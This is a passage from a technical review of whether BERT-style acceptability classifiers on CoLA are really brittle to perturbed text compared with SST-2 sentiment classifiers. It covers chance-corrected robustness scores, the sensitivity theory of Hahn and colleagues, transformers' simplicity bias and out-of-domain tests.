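Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, counted how often a BERT classifier trained on CoLA accepts shuffled sentences. They used 967 of the 1,043 sentences in CoLA's validation set, leaving out those too short to shuffle. The classifier accepted 185 of these sentences (19%) when groups of three words were shuffled, and 114 (12%) when groups of two were shuffled.

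The classifier's accuracy on shuffled sentences depends on how those sentences are labelled. If they all count as unacceptable, its accuracy rises from 81% on the three-word shuffles to 88% on the harsher two-word shuffles. If they keep their original labels, about 70% of which are "acceptable", the highest accuracy the same answers could achieve falls from about 49% to about 42%.

Some of the classifier's 185 acceptances may have been correct. Al-Negheimish and colleagues were not impressed by the 81% because they hold that shuffling destroys the grammar, so the classifier should have accepted none of the sentences. But they required only that the new order differ from the old one, and the sentences are short, with a median of seven words. "Kim left early because it rained" splits into two groups of three words, and the only other order is "because it rained Kim left early", which is also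 grammatical. Someone would have to read the shuffled sentences to know how many of the acceptances were correct.

To fix this, they give the classifier a third answer, "invalid". They shuffle training sentences in groups of one, two and three words, label the results "invalid", and mix them with an equal number of ordinary examples. Then they add an output for the new label and fine-tune as usual. The resulting CoLA classifiers marked as invalid 98% of sentences shuffled word by word, 92% of those shuffled in two-word groups and 93% of those shuffled in three-word groups. They wrongly flagged only 2.3% of sentences in normal order.

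An "invalid" label would help researchers compare tasks. Sentiment classifiers have to call a shuffled review positive or negative, while acceptability classifiers can call it unacceptable. If sentiment classifiers had "invalid" as a third label, both could reject the same damaged text, and researchers could score them by the same rule. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tried the method on inference, question answering and commonsense reasoning, but not on sentiment.

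The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same kind of damage, which is a clear limit of the method. They did not try missing verbs or misspellings. They did check whether the skill carries over to another task. They first trained BERT to separate normal from shuffled Wikipedia sentences, then used it in a reading-comprehension system without an "invalid" answer. The system still gave shuffled questions the same answers as before.

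### Different floors

Even with correct labels, the robustness scores would not be comparable, because random guessing scores differently on the two metrics. If a perturbation made BERT guess at random, its robustness score would still be 0.50/0.935, or 0.53, on SST-2, but 0 on CoLA.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoid this by measuring how much of a classifier's advantage over chance survives:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

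Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores on the original and the perturbed text, and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. R is 1 minus $s$, the lost share in Pham and colleagues' shuffling test, so a value of 1 means no loss. (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis multiply it by 100 and report percentages.) For CoLA, $c$ is 0, so R equals the robustness score. For SST-2, where $c$ is 0.5, the two differ. Writing $r$ for the robustness score,

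$$1 - R = \frac{s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}\,(1 - r) = \frac{0.935}{0.435}\,(1 - r) \approx 2.15\,(1 - r)$$

Every loss on SST-2 is thus a little over twice as large as the robustness score shows. When Neerudu and colleagues changed characters, BERT's accuracy fell to about 0.785, so R is (0.785 − 0.5)/(0.935 − 0.5), or about 0.66. The table gives the same calculation for all eight perturbations.

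| Perturbation | SST-2, robustness score | SST-2, R | CoLA, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop verbs | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Swap words | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Change characters | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Drop nouns | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Drop the last word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Drop the first word | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Add irrelevant words | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Switch gender | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

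The correction matters most for misspelling, where the gap between the tasks shrinks from 0.70 to 0.52. Under the other perturbations, the sentiment classifier had lost so little that doubling the loss barely changes its score. Its average falls from 0.96 to 0.91, while the average for CoLA stays at 0.39. The different floors make the sentiment classifier look more robust than it is, but account for only about a tenth of the average gap.

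Matthews correlation and accuracy are still different measures after this adjustment, but the difference is probably small here. If half of the reviews are positive and the classifier makes equally many mistakes on positive and negative reviews, its Matthews correlation is 2 × accuracy − 1, and the ratio of two such correlations is exactly R.

### Drift towards one answer

Damaged text can also push a classifier towards a single answer. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores a positive review +2 and a negative one −2, and labels anything above 0 positive. If a perturbation lowers the scores to −1 and −5, the classifier labels both reviews negative and its accuracy falls to 50%, even though the positive review still scores 4 points higher than the negative one.

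Centred accuracy corrects for this. For each perturbation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis average each answer's score over all the test items, subtract that average from the answer's score on every item, and then pick the highest-scoring answer for each item. In the example the average is −3, and subtracting it gives +2 and −2 again, so both answers are right. The method doesn't use the correct labels, so it can't raise accuracy by fitting them.

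Perturbation can make a model favour one answer much more often. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three possible answers. The model gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the intact items and 87% of those without nouns. Without nouns, it kept 22% of its advantage over guessing by ordinary accuracy, but 49% by centred accuracy, which corrects for this shift. A classifier fine-tuned on one task may shift less than this prompted, general-purpose model.

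Centring is harder to justify for acceptability. A classifier can be right to call nearly every verbless sentence unacceptable, and subtracting the average score would change some of those answers to "acceptable" merely because the sentences are less bad than the rest. The result could show whether the classifier's scores still partly reflect the original labels, but not whether it judges the damaged sentences correctly.

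Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used uncentred scores to test four fine-tuned encoders on CoLA, including ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Their Matthews correlations fell from between 0.44 and 0.59 on clean text to between 0.01 and 0.03 after a full shuffle, and to between 0.04 and 0.05 without verbs. These similar scores are less surprising because a perfect judge would also score close to 0.

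### Checking adversarial examples

An adversarial attack is supposed to change a classifier's answer without changing the correct one, so it depends even more on the original label staying correct. Wang, Xu and colleagues checked this in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) by attacking classifiers for five GLUE tasks, including SST-2, with existing methods. One method replaces important words with typos ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"), another replaces them with synonyms, and others rewrite the syntax. Five crowd workers then labelled each example that had passed an automatic filter. The researchers kept an example only if at least four workers chose the original label.

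About 90% of the generated examples failed, and the paper's abstract describes them as having changed the meaning or misled the annotators. But the automatic filter had already discarded 60% to 80% of the examples because they didn't fool the other classifiers or altered too many words, and neither fault makes a label wrong. Of the examples that people saw, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label. So 50% to 70% of the examples that people saw were still ambiguous or mislabelled.

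On film reviews, agreement between the workers varied considerably with the type of edit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.50 for typos but only 0.20 for one of the synonym methods. A misspelled "foolish" is still recognisable, whereas a poorly chosen synonym can remove the opinion from the sentence.

The collection leaves out CoLA because, according to Wang and colleagues, it has "no well-defined automatic adversarial attacks". Attacks usually change the wording while preserving the meaning, but that doesn't guarantee that a sentence stays acceptable. For example, "What do a barometer measure?" means the same as the original question but is ungrammatical, so its label changes. For a similar reason, they added random web addresses and user names to distract the classifier only in the sentiment and inference tasks, since they thought this might affect acceptability.

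The exclusion is sensible, but it means that their human-checked examples can't be used to compare the two tasks. The examples do show that sentiment classifiers aren't always stable. A large version of BERT classified only 33% of the altered reviews correctly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had selected examples that fooled several BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, so this figure estimates BERT's accuracy against a determined attacker and can't be compared with the scores on randomly damaged text.

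### What remains of the gap

When researchers delete or shuffle words, most of the drop in CoLA scores could come from classifiers correctly rejecting sentences that the edits made unacceptable. Edits that don't change a sentence's acceptability would give better evidence of brittleness, but existing tests include only a few that might qualify.

Switching gender is one of them. It is a weak test, and the gap nearly disappears, with an R of 0.95 for CoLA and 1.00 for SST-2. The test itself may cause the remaining difference. If the program changes only the pronoun, "Mary hurt herself" becomes "Mary hurt himself", which is unacceptable. A perfect judge would score 0.95 if this happened to 3% of the acceptable sentences.

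Swapping two nouns produces a much larger gap. In Pham and colleagues' balanced test, R was 0.44 for the acceptability classifiers and 0.96 for the sentiment classifiers. Some of the acceptability classifiers' loss will come from correctly rejecting swaps that broke the grammar, but nobody counted those cases.

Of the perturbations, misspelling is the most likely to reveal real brittleness. CoLA's labels concern grammar and meaning, so a reader who can work out the intended words should give most sentences the same label as before. Yet BERT keeps only 0.14 of its score on CoLA, compared with 0.66 on SST-2. A perfect judge would score that low only if the typos had made 94% of the acceptable sentences unacceptable. Some typos do affect grammar. For example, changing one letter turns "The children has eaten the bread" into the acceptable "The children had eaten the bread". This probably doesn't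 happen often enough to explain the result, though at the misspelling rate Neerudu and colleagues used, some sentences may have been impossible to recover. What counts as acceptable also depends on the use, since a company that filters text for publication may well want misspelled sentences rejected.

Sinha and colleagues avoided the label problem by withholding word positions from the model instead of altering the sentences. Their scores give an R of about 0.76 on SST-2 and 0.04 on CoLA, so CoLA depends much more on word order than SST-2 does. This difference reflects the tasks themselves, and a classifier is not brittle just because it uses word order when the task requires it.

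Relabelling a sample of the perturbed sentences would settle much of this. Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute to check each text, which is why they stopped at 200 usable examples per dataset for the edits most likely to change the meaning. At that speed, one person would need about 27 hours to check 200 CoLA sentences for each of the eight perturbations in the table. Researchers could also write label-preserving edits by hand, such as replacing "ferry" with "barge", much as people write contrast sets to test classifiers on small, deliberate changes. A drop on those sentences would be much harder to attribute to a change in the correct answer.

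## Sensitivity: how many parts of a text can change the label

Changing one word can make almost any grammatical sentence ungrammatical, while most film reviews stay clearly positive or negative after losing several words. Sensitivity, a measure from theoretical computer science, captures this difference by counting the separate parts of an input that can each change the output. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) extended it from strings of bits to text in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, to explain why some tasks are harder to learn than others. Their measure also gives a reason to expect acceptability and sentiment classifiers to differ in robustness because of the tasks themselves.

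### Parity and majority

A Boolean function takes a string of $n$ bits, each with two possible values, and returns one of two answers. Its sensitivity at an input $x$ is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped one at a time:

$$s(f,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise.

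In a five-word text where every word is positive or negative, the parity function outputs whether the number of negative words is even. Flipping any word changes that number by one, so the output always changes and the sensitivity is 5. The majority function outputs whether positive words outnumber negative ones. If the split is 4 to 1, no single flip can change the output, so the sensitivity is 0. If it is 3 to 2, flipping any of the three words in the majority changes the output, but flipping either of the other two does not, so the sensitivity is 3.

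| Positive words | Number of such texts | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 or 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Average over all 32 | | 5 | 1.875 |

If random noise flips each word with probability $p$, the chance that the answer changes is at most $p$ times the average sensitivity. For $p = 0.1$, this limit is 50% for parity and 19% for majority, while the exact chances are 34% and 16%.

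### Replacing words in a review

A word has no single opposite to flip to, and most random replacements produce nonsense. Hahn and colleagues therefore count only replacements that are likely in context. They choose a set $P$ of word positions, keep the rest of the text, and have a language model fill the gaps several times. The subset sensitivity is the variance of the classifier's output over the resulting texts:

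$$s(f,x,P)=\operatorname{Var}\left(f(X)\mid X\text{ agrees with }x\text{ outside }P\right)$$

The output runs from −1 for a negative review to +1 for a positive one. The variance is 0 if every version gets the same output, and 1 if half get −1 and half get +1.

One of their examples is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The language model replaced "gorgeous" with words such as "brilliant", "stylish" and "charming", because the other adjectives make a negative word unlikely. Every version scored +1, so the subset sensitivity is 0.0. In the other example, "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included "honest" (+1), "true" (0.5) and "bleak" (−1), and the subset sensitivity is 0.58.

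Replacing one word at a time can miss changes that need several words. If the whole phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive" goes, nothing is left to keep its replacement friendly. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide the text into blocks that don't overlap, add up the subset sensitivities of the blocks, and use the division that gives the highest total. This total is the block sensitivity:

$$bs(f,x)=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_m}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}s(f,x,P_j)$$

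The "gorgeous" review has one block that can change the label, and its block sensitivity is 0.93. The "painfully funny" review has three such blocks and a block sensitivity of 1.88. One of the three replacements changed "bad behavior" to "bad movies", which switched the classifier to negative, although many readers would still take the sentence as praise. The estimate therefore includes some of the classifier's mistakes.

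Average sensitivity also depends on which texts are included. Acceptability is more like a checklist than like parity, since a sentence is acceptable only if nothing is wrong with it. Suppose a sentence has five parts, each right or wrong. If all are right, changing any of them changes the label, so the sensitivity is 5. If exactly one is wrong, only correcting that part changes the label, so the sensitivity is 1. With two or more faults, it is 0. Averaged over all 32 combinations, the checklist's sensitivity is 0.31, well below that of majority. But linguists' examples mostly have either no faults or one. If 70% of the sentences in a collection have no faults and 30% have one, the average is 3.8.

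### A limit on classifiers that average

Many older text classifiers score every run of $k$ neighbouring words, average the scores and turn the average into an answer:

$$f(x)=h\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}g_i(x_i,\dots,x_{i+k-1})\right)$$

Proposition 1 in Hahn and colleagues' paper limits the block sensitivity of any such classifier:

$$bs(f,x)\leq 2L^2C^2k^2$$

In these formulas, $n$ is the number of words in the text and $k$ is the number in each window. The function $g_i$ turns a window into a vector, and $C$ is the vector's maximum length. The function $h$ turns the average vector into the output, which changes by at most $L$ times the distance the average moves. A classifier that averages word vectors has $k = 1$, and one that uses pairs of words has $k = 2$.

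The proof starts from the fact that replacing a block of $|P|$ words affects at most $k|P|$ windows. Each window's vector can move by at most $2C$, so the average moves by at most $2Ck|P|/n$ and the output by at most $L$ times that. Variance is half the expected squared difference between two random versions, so the block contributes at most $2L^2C^2k^2|P|^2/n^2$. The block lengths add up to $n$, so their squares add up to at most $n^2$, and the length of the text cancels out.

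Because of that cancellation, a classifier that averages single words with $L = C = 1$ can't have a block sensitivity above 2, however long the text is, whereas the parity of 100 words has a block sensitivity of 100. Larger weights raise the limit, but for any fixed weights the classifier can't compute parity on long enough texts. The checklist is difficult for a similar reason. One fault among $n$ words moves the average by about $1/n$, so $h$ must respond more abruptly as the sentence gets longer. It doesn't have to respond this abruptly to classify a review whose words are mostly positive or mostly negative.

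The proposition doesn't directly limit BERT, which is not a classifier of this type. It also doesn't limit LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and can compute parity exactly. But a network can fail to learn a function that it is able to represent. When Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on artificial functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits, the networks learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly but did little better than chance on the most sensitive ones after 100,000 training steps.

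### Where acceptability and sentiment fall

Hahn and colleagues then estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks, using at least 150 examples for most of them. XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps in any order, proposed ten replacements for each block, and for the tasks discussed here a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier labelled the resulting texts. Since a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, they tried only runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of larger pieces, each a seventh of the text. Testing only these subsets makes the estimates too low. On 20 short film reviews, it reduced the average from 1.59 to 1.35 but hardly changed which reviews scored as more sensitive.

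The paper's abstract reports higher sensitivity for GLUE tasks than for simple text classification, such as judging product reviews or telling opinion from fact. This is true of the GLUE tasks as a group, but SST-2 is an exception. Its sensitivity is very similar to that of the simple tasks, where most inputs score below 3. STS-B and QQP, which involves detecting duplicate questions, are also low. CoLA is among the GLUE tasks with substantially higher scores, although RTE, MRPC and WSC, a pronoun-resolution task, score highest. The paper plots the averages for CoLA and SST-2 but doesn't print them, so their ranking is more certain than any estimate of the gap between them.

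Length doesn't explain the difference, because longer texts can have more blocks but CoLA's sentences are short. In the simple classification tasks, sensitivity rises steeply with length among very short texts and then levels off, presumably because further words mostly repeat an opinion already expressed. In CoLA it keeps rising with length, as expected if each extra phrase is another place where an error can occur.

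Hahn and colleagues had people label the altered texts for 60 SST-2 reviews and 30 RTE items, because a brittle classifier could make a task look more sensitive than it is. Sensitivity computed from people's labels correlated with sensitivity computed from RoBERTa's at 0.85 for SST-2 and 0.91 for RTE. People's labels gave somewhat lower values for RTE, but RTE was still clearly more sensitive than SST-2. In another experiment, 30 participants looked for as many separate places as they could where rewriting the text would change its label, and they found more in RTE than in SST-2.

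Neither check included CoLA, so its high score depends entirely on RoBERTa's labels. If RoBERTa wrongly labels a sentence unacceptable because it contains an unfamiliar verb, that error is included in the sensitivity attributed to acceptability. Hahn and colleagues also fine-tuned XLNet on CoLA's training sentences so that its suggested replacements would resemble them, including their errors. This is reasonable for measuring the dataset, but a language model trained only on ordinary prose would introduce fewer errors and probably give a lower sensitivity.

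Sensitivity predicts which tasks are hard for simple models. Across tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and a model's improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors, −0.82 for an LSTM without pre-training, and −0.05 for RoBERTa. So a sensitive task isn't necessarily difficult for a pre-trained model, at least on clean text.

Sensitivity also varies within SST-2. Hahn and colleagues used the treebank's phrase labels to compare the parts of 445 reviews. The sensitive reviews mixed positive and negative phrases, like the "painfully funny" example, which is positive overall but contains five negative phrases and three positive ones. RoBERTa made more mistakes on these reviews than on the others. Random edits probably do much of their damage on these reviews too, which an average robustness score would not show.

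### Why transformers tend towards low sensitivity

BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 are all transformers, networks in which each position in the text repeatedly takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs on strings of bits. They trained both kinds of network on 1,000 randomly labeled strings of 40 bits until the networks made no errors on those strings. Both learned more sensitive functions as training went on, but the transformers ended with much less sensitive ones than the LSTMs. Before any training, about one in 30,000 of 10 million LSTMs with random weights computed the parity of five bits, while none of 10 million random transformers did.

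The result didn't hold for sentiment. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on film reviews and measured how often replacing a word with a random one changed the label. The transformers were not less sensitive than the LSTMs. RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate than either, which suggests that pre-training may matter more here than the network's design.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, propose an explanation for the results on bits. Because attention averages over positions, one bit among $n$ usually has an influence of about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this difference until it reverses the answer. Layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its values, can do this when the spread is close to zero. But then a slight change to the weights alters the spread, and the difference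 is no longer magnified enough.

They measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a tiny random nudge to the weights. Their main theorem says that, for very long inputs,

$$\text{sharpness}\ \geq\ \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{2n}-\text{a term that shrinks as the network gets wider}$$

For functions that output only −1 or +1, the 2 disappears. Parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, so its sharpness can't fall much below 1 in a wide network. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, so the lower limit on its sharpness goes to zero. A transformer that computes parity therefore lies in a sharp minimum, a small region of weight space where the error is low but rises steeply on all sides. Training, which adjusts the weights gradually, tends to find flatter minima.

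Hahn and Rofin's experiments support this. When they trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose with length for parity but stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions. Measured across all 1,024 strings, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and training on fewer strings lowered their sensitivity further.

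Two papers from February 2026 extend this work to noise. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits but kept the labels of the original strings. The networks still learned some functions, including parity and majority over a few of the bits. They usually failed to learn random functions of five to eight bits, even though their accuracy on noisy test data was nearly the best possible. This happens because the best guess from a noisy input often follows a simpler rule than the true one. For example, if the true rule answers "yes" to most inputs and the noise is heavy enough, the best guess is always "yes".

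Peters and colleagues then built a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one do about equally well on noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. They learned the true one only when the researchers added a reward for sensitivity, of about the right strength, to the training objective. The classifier that Talman and colleagues trained on verbless CoLA sentences may likewise have learned a less sensitive rule than the true one. But Peters and colleagues used independent bit flips at fairly high rates and didn't test natural language.

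*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) objects that average sensitivity considers changes to only one input at a time. It proposes noise stability, the average of $f(X)f(Y)$, where $Y$ is a copy of $X$ with noise applied to all its inputs at once. For five bits and the 10% noise used earlier, noise stability is 0.33 for parity and 0.69 for majority. This measure is closer to robustness tests, since shuffling or heavy misspelling affects most of a sentence.

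Haris and colleagues also measured how much each token influences the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Google's language model Gemma. In sequences of 256 tokens, five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. Rewarding noise stability during training helped models learn parity, modular addition and next-word prediction faster. The researchers did not test whether it makes a fine-tuned classifier more robust to damaged text.

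### From a sensitive task to a brittle classifier

Hahn and Rofin call a network "brittle" if it fails when its weights change, which is different from failing when the text changes. Their results therefore don't show that acceptability classifiers are brittle to text changes, even if acceptability is sensitive and transformers are bad at sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin warn that their results "do not by themselves have implications for *real-world generalization*". Their theorem also concerns very long inputs, while most CoLA sentences are only a few words long.

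The theorem also averages over all possible strings with equal weight, so a checklist has a very low average sensitivity, about 0.00004 for a sentence with 20 parts. If acceptability resembles a checklist, the theorem doesn't imply that it is hard to learn, even though the sentences linguists choose to print are highly sensitive.

A classifier can be highly sensitive and still be accurate. An accurate parity classifier changes its answer every time a bit flips, and a perfect judge of grammar would reject most sentences that lack a verb. Hahn and colleagues likewise distinguish sensitive tasks, where changing the input changes the true label, from brittle models, whose output changes even when the true label doesn't. Showing that a CoLA classifier is brittle would therefore require evidence that it is more sensitive than the people whose judgments it imitates.

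Another reason for caution is that classifiers don't always do worse on damaged text when the task is more sensitive. RTE and MRPC are more sensitive than CoLA, but both held up far better in Pham and colleagues' shuffling test. STS-B has low sensitivity, yet removing the nouns damages performance badly. This mismatch can arise because block sensitivity counts only replacements that suit the dataset. Swapping one company's name for another can reverse an RTE answer, but shuffling may keep all the names intact. In CoLA, almost any damage pushes the answer towards "unacceptable".

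Low sensitivity can also be misleading, because it can come from surface cues. Hahn and colleagues expect such cues to lower a task's measured sensitivity, since a label that follows from one word depends little on the rest of the text. None of their 15 tasks involved hate speech, but by the same reasoning, a dataset in which a slur nearly always determines the label would have low sensitivity, whether or not the slur justified the label.

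Transformers' tendency towards low sensitivity can't explain the collapse on CoLA either, because it would have the opposite effect. A classifier that isn't sensitive enough keeps accepting sentences after they have lost a verb, which raises its score under the original labels.

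## Whether acceptability classifiers learn grammar or surface cues

Even a perfect judge of grammar would score close to zero on verbless CoLA sentences, so researchers can't tell from the collapse on damaged text whether the classifiers have learned grammar or overfitted to surface cues. They can test for overfitting in other ways. An overfitted classifier should make mistakes when an edit removes a cue without changing how acceptable the sentence is. It should do worse on sentences from unfamiliar publications, where the cues may not hold. Its answers should also depend on properties such as length, punctuation or particular words.

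### Clues in single words

The words of a CoLA sentence predict its label very poorly when their order is removed. Warstadt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sum of each sentence's word vectors. Its Matthews correlation was 0.06 on sentences from the publications used in training and 0.10 on sentences from other publications. The RoBERTa model without word positions scored 0.02. If certain verbs appeared mostly in unacceptable sentences, both classifiers should have been able to use that pattern.

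Recognising which publication a sentence came from wouldn't help a classifier much either. The share of acceptable sentences ranges from 57% to 85% across CoLA's 23 sources, so a classifier given only the source would be most accurate if it labelled every sentence acceptable, which gives a Matthews correlation of 0.

No published study appears to have tested how well length, punctuation and capitalization alone predict CoLA's labels, although the experiment would be easy to run. Warstadt and colleagues print a random sample of ten sentences from CoLA, and the only one that starts with a lowercase letter, "many evidence was provided", is unacceptable. One sentence is not evidence of a pattern, but it would be worth checking how the other sentences that start with a lowercase letter are labelled.

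### Sentences from unfamiliar publications

Warstadt and colleagues tested transfer on the six publications they had held back from training. Their classifiers were LSTMs, most of which had first learned to tell real sentences from fake ones. The researchers made the fake sentences by shuffling some of the words in real text or by sampling from a language model. The table gives Matthews correlations.

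| Judge | Publications used in training | Other publications |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Classifier with GloVe word vectors | 0.300 | 0.135 |
| The same, without CoLA training | 0.302 | 0.063 |
| Language model with a cut-off | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| Linguistics students, majority verdict | 0.695 | 0.815 |

The students agreed with the published labels more often on sentences from the new publications, though they judged only about 100 sentences of each kind. The language model, which used CoLA only to set a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable scores, did about equally well on both kinds. But all the LSTM classifiers trained on CoLA did worse on the new publications, and Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had specialised somewhat in the phenomena of the training set.

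The GloVe classifier that was never trained on CoLA labels still fell from 0.302 to 0.063, so something other than overfitting to CoLA must have lowered its score. Each test set has only about 530 sentences, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the best classifier's loss of 0.06 could be due to chance.

A further experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. Warstadt and colleagues divided the publications in five other ways and trained 20 classifiers on each division. Scores were lower on the unfamiliar publications in five of the six divisions, counting the original. On average they fell from 0.32 to 0.24, a loss of about a quarter. BERT lost an average of 61% of its CoLA score under Neerudu and colleagues' perturbations. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that overfitting to particular publications does not explain most of BERT's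 loss.

This test would miss any cue that linguists' examples share, such as the frequent use of short sentences about John and Mary. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested CoLA-trained classifiers on 304,277 items from high-school English exams. They made each item by filling the blank in a multiple-choice question, and labelled it acceptable if the answer was correct and unacceptable if it was wrong.

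| Model | CoLA | Exam items | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 0.743 | 0.379 | 51% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.699 | 0.259 | 37% |
| BERT-base | 0.598 | 0.177 | 30% |
| GPT-2 | 0.473 | 0.102 | 22% |
| GPT-3.5, not fine-tuned | 0.550 | 0.308 | 56% |

People who had read instructions and a few CoLA examples scored 0.590 on the exam items, well above every model's score. BERT-base's sentiment accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 89.4% on unfamiliar reviews.

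These are large losses, but the exam items differ from CoLA in content as well as source. An item can contain several sentences, or a question and its answer. One unacceptable item is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The problem is mostly that the answer contradicts itself, and CoLA leaves out examples that are merely odd in context. A wrong exam answer can also produce a grammatical sentence with the wrong meaning. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to how much the test differs from the training data.

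GPT-3.5 helps to show how much of the loss comes from the items. It was given one example of each label and no fine-tuning, so it can't have overfitted to CoLA's training sentences, but it still lost 44% of its score. ELECTRA-large lost only slightly more, at 49%. BERT-base lost 70%, so overfitting could explain more of its loss. However, Yang and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5 may have been pre-trained on the test data. If that data included CoLA's labels, its CoLA score would be too high and its loss exaggerated.

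### Grammar learned unevenly

A classifier can learn some rules of grammar and miss others, and a single score doesn't show which. Warstadt and colleagues therefore wrote simple test sentences for five grammatical contrasts that they expected most people to judge perfectly. The table compares the best result from any classifier trained on CoLA with the language model's result.

| Contrast | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Best classifier | Language model |
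|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Bo read the book | Bo the book read | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Verbs that need an agent | The bubble popped | The bubble blew | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Subject-verb agreement | My friend has to go | My friend have to go | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Questions | What did John fry? | What did John fry the potato? | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Reflexive pronouns | I amused myself | I amused herself | 0.15 | 0.15 |

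The word-order result is hard to explain by word cues, because each set of test sentences contains the same words in five different orders, only one of which is acceptable. A classifier that ignored order couldn't tell them apart. The classifier that scored 0.99 was the one with GloVe vectors, which lost more than half its score on unfamiliar publications, so learning basic word order evidently didn't prevent that loss.

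On agreement and questions, the language model did much better than the classifiers, so ordinary text contains enough information to learn these rules. Warstadt and colleagues suspect that CoLA has too few relevant examples, since errors in word form make up only about 6% of the corpus. A classifier that hasn't learned these rules would make mistakes on clean sentences even if it didn't rely on any surface cue.

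Pre-trained transformers closed some of the gaps. In *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt and Bowman (2019) labelled CoLA's 1,043 development sentences for 13 classes of grammatical phenomena and compared the best LSTM with BERT and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. On CoLA as a whole, the LSTM averaged 0.32, GPT 0.53 and BERT 0.58, compared with 0.70 for individual students.

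BERT, GPT and the LSTM all did best on simple sentences such as "Bo ate an apple". Their scores on passives and other unusual arrangements of a verb's subject and objects were nearly as high as their overall scores. Questions were difficult for all three. BERT and GPT had an especially large lead over the LSTM on reflexive pronouns and on phrases separated from the words they belong to, as in "Bo practiced on the train an important presentation". The LSTM did about as well as the others on sentences with optional modifiers, such as "Sue exercises in the morning".

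This pattern looks like partial knowledge of grammar, but it doesn't rule out reliance on local cues. In "What do you think I ate?", the missing object after "ate" is acceptable only because of "what" at the start, and a classifier has to connect the two. A classifier that relied on local cues would also fail on such sentences. Warstadt and Bowman call their results purely correlational.

They also found that embedded questions and ellipsis often occur together in the development set, largely because of one article about sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who". That article is among the six publications held out of training, so low scores on embedded questions may be partly due to the unfamiliar source.

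BERT's and GPT's scores fell steadily as sentences got longer. This could mean they use length as a cue, but longer sentences also tend to have more complicated grammar and more places for a mistake.

### When a cue and a rule both fit

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested directly whether models rely more on grammatical features or surface cues. They trained classifiers on artificial sentences in which a grammatical feature and a surface cue each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on sentences where the two disagreed. Their dataset is called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS).

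For example, every positive training sentence might resemble "The boy is painting a fence" and every negative one "A boy painted the fence". A classifier could learn either that positive sentences have a main verb ending in "-ing" or that they have "the" before "a". In the test, "A boy is painting the fence" fits only the grammatical rule, and "The boy painted a fence" fits only the surface cue. The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and those the grammatical rule gives. It is 1 if the classifier always follows that rule and −1 if it always follows the surface cue.

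Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The surface features were sentence length, whether the first word is "the", whether "the" occurs at all, whether "the" comes before "a", and whether the sentence is in title case. The researchers pre-trained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. In control tasks with only one useful feature, most models learned both kinds almost perfectly. The main experiment therefore measured which feature a model relies on when it can use either.

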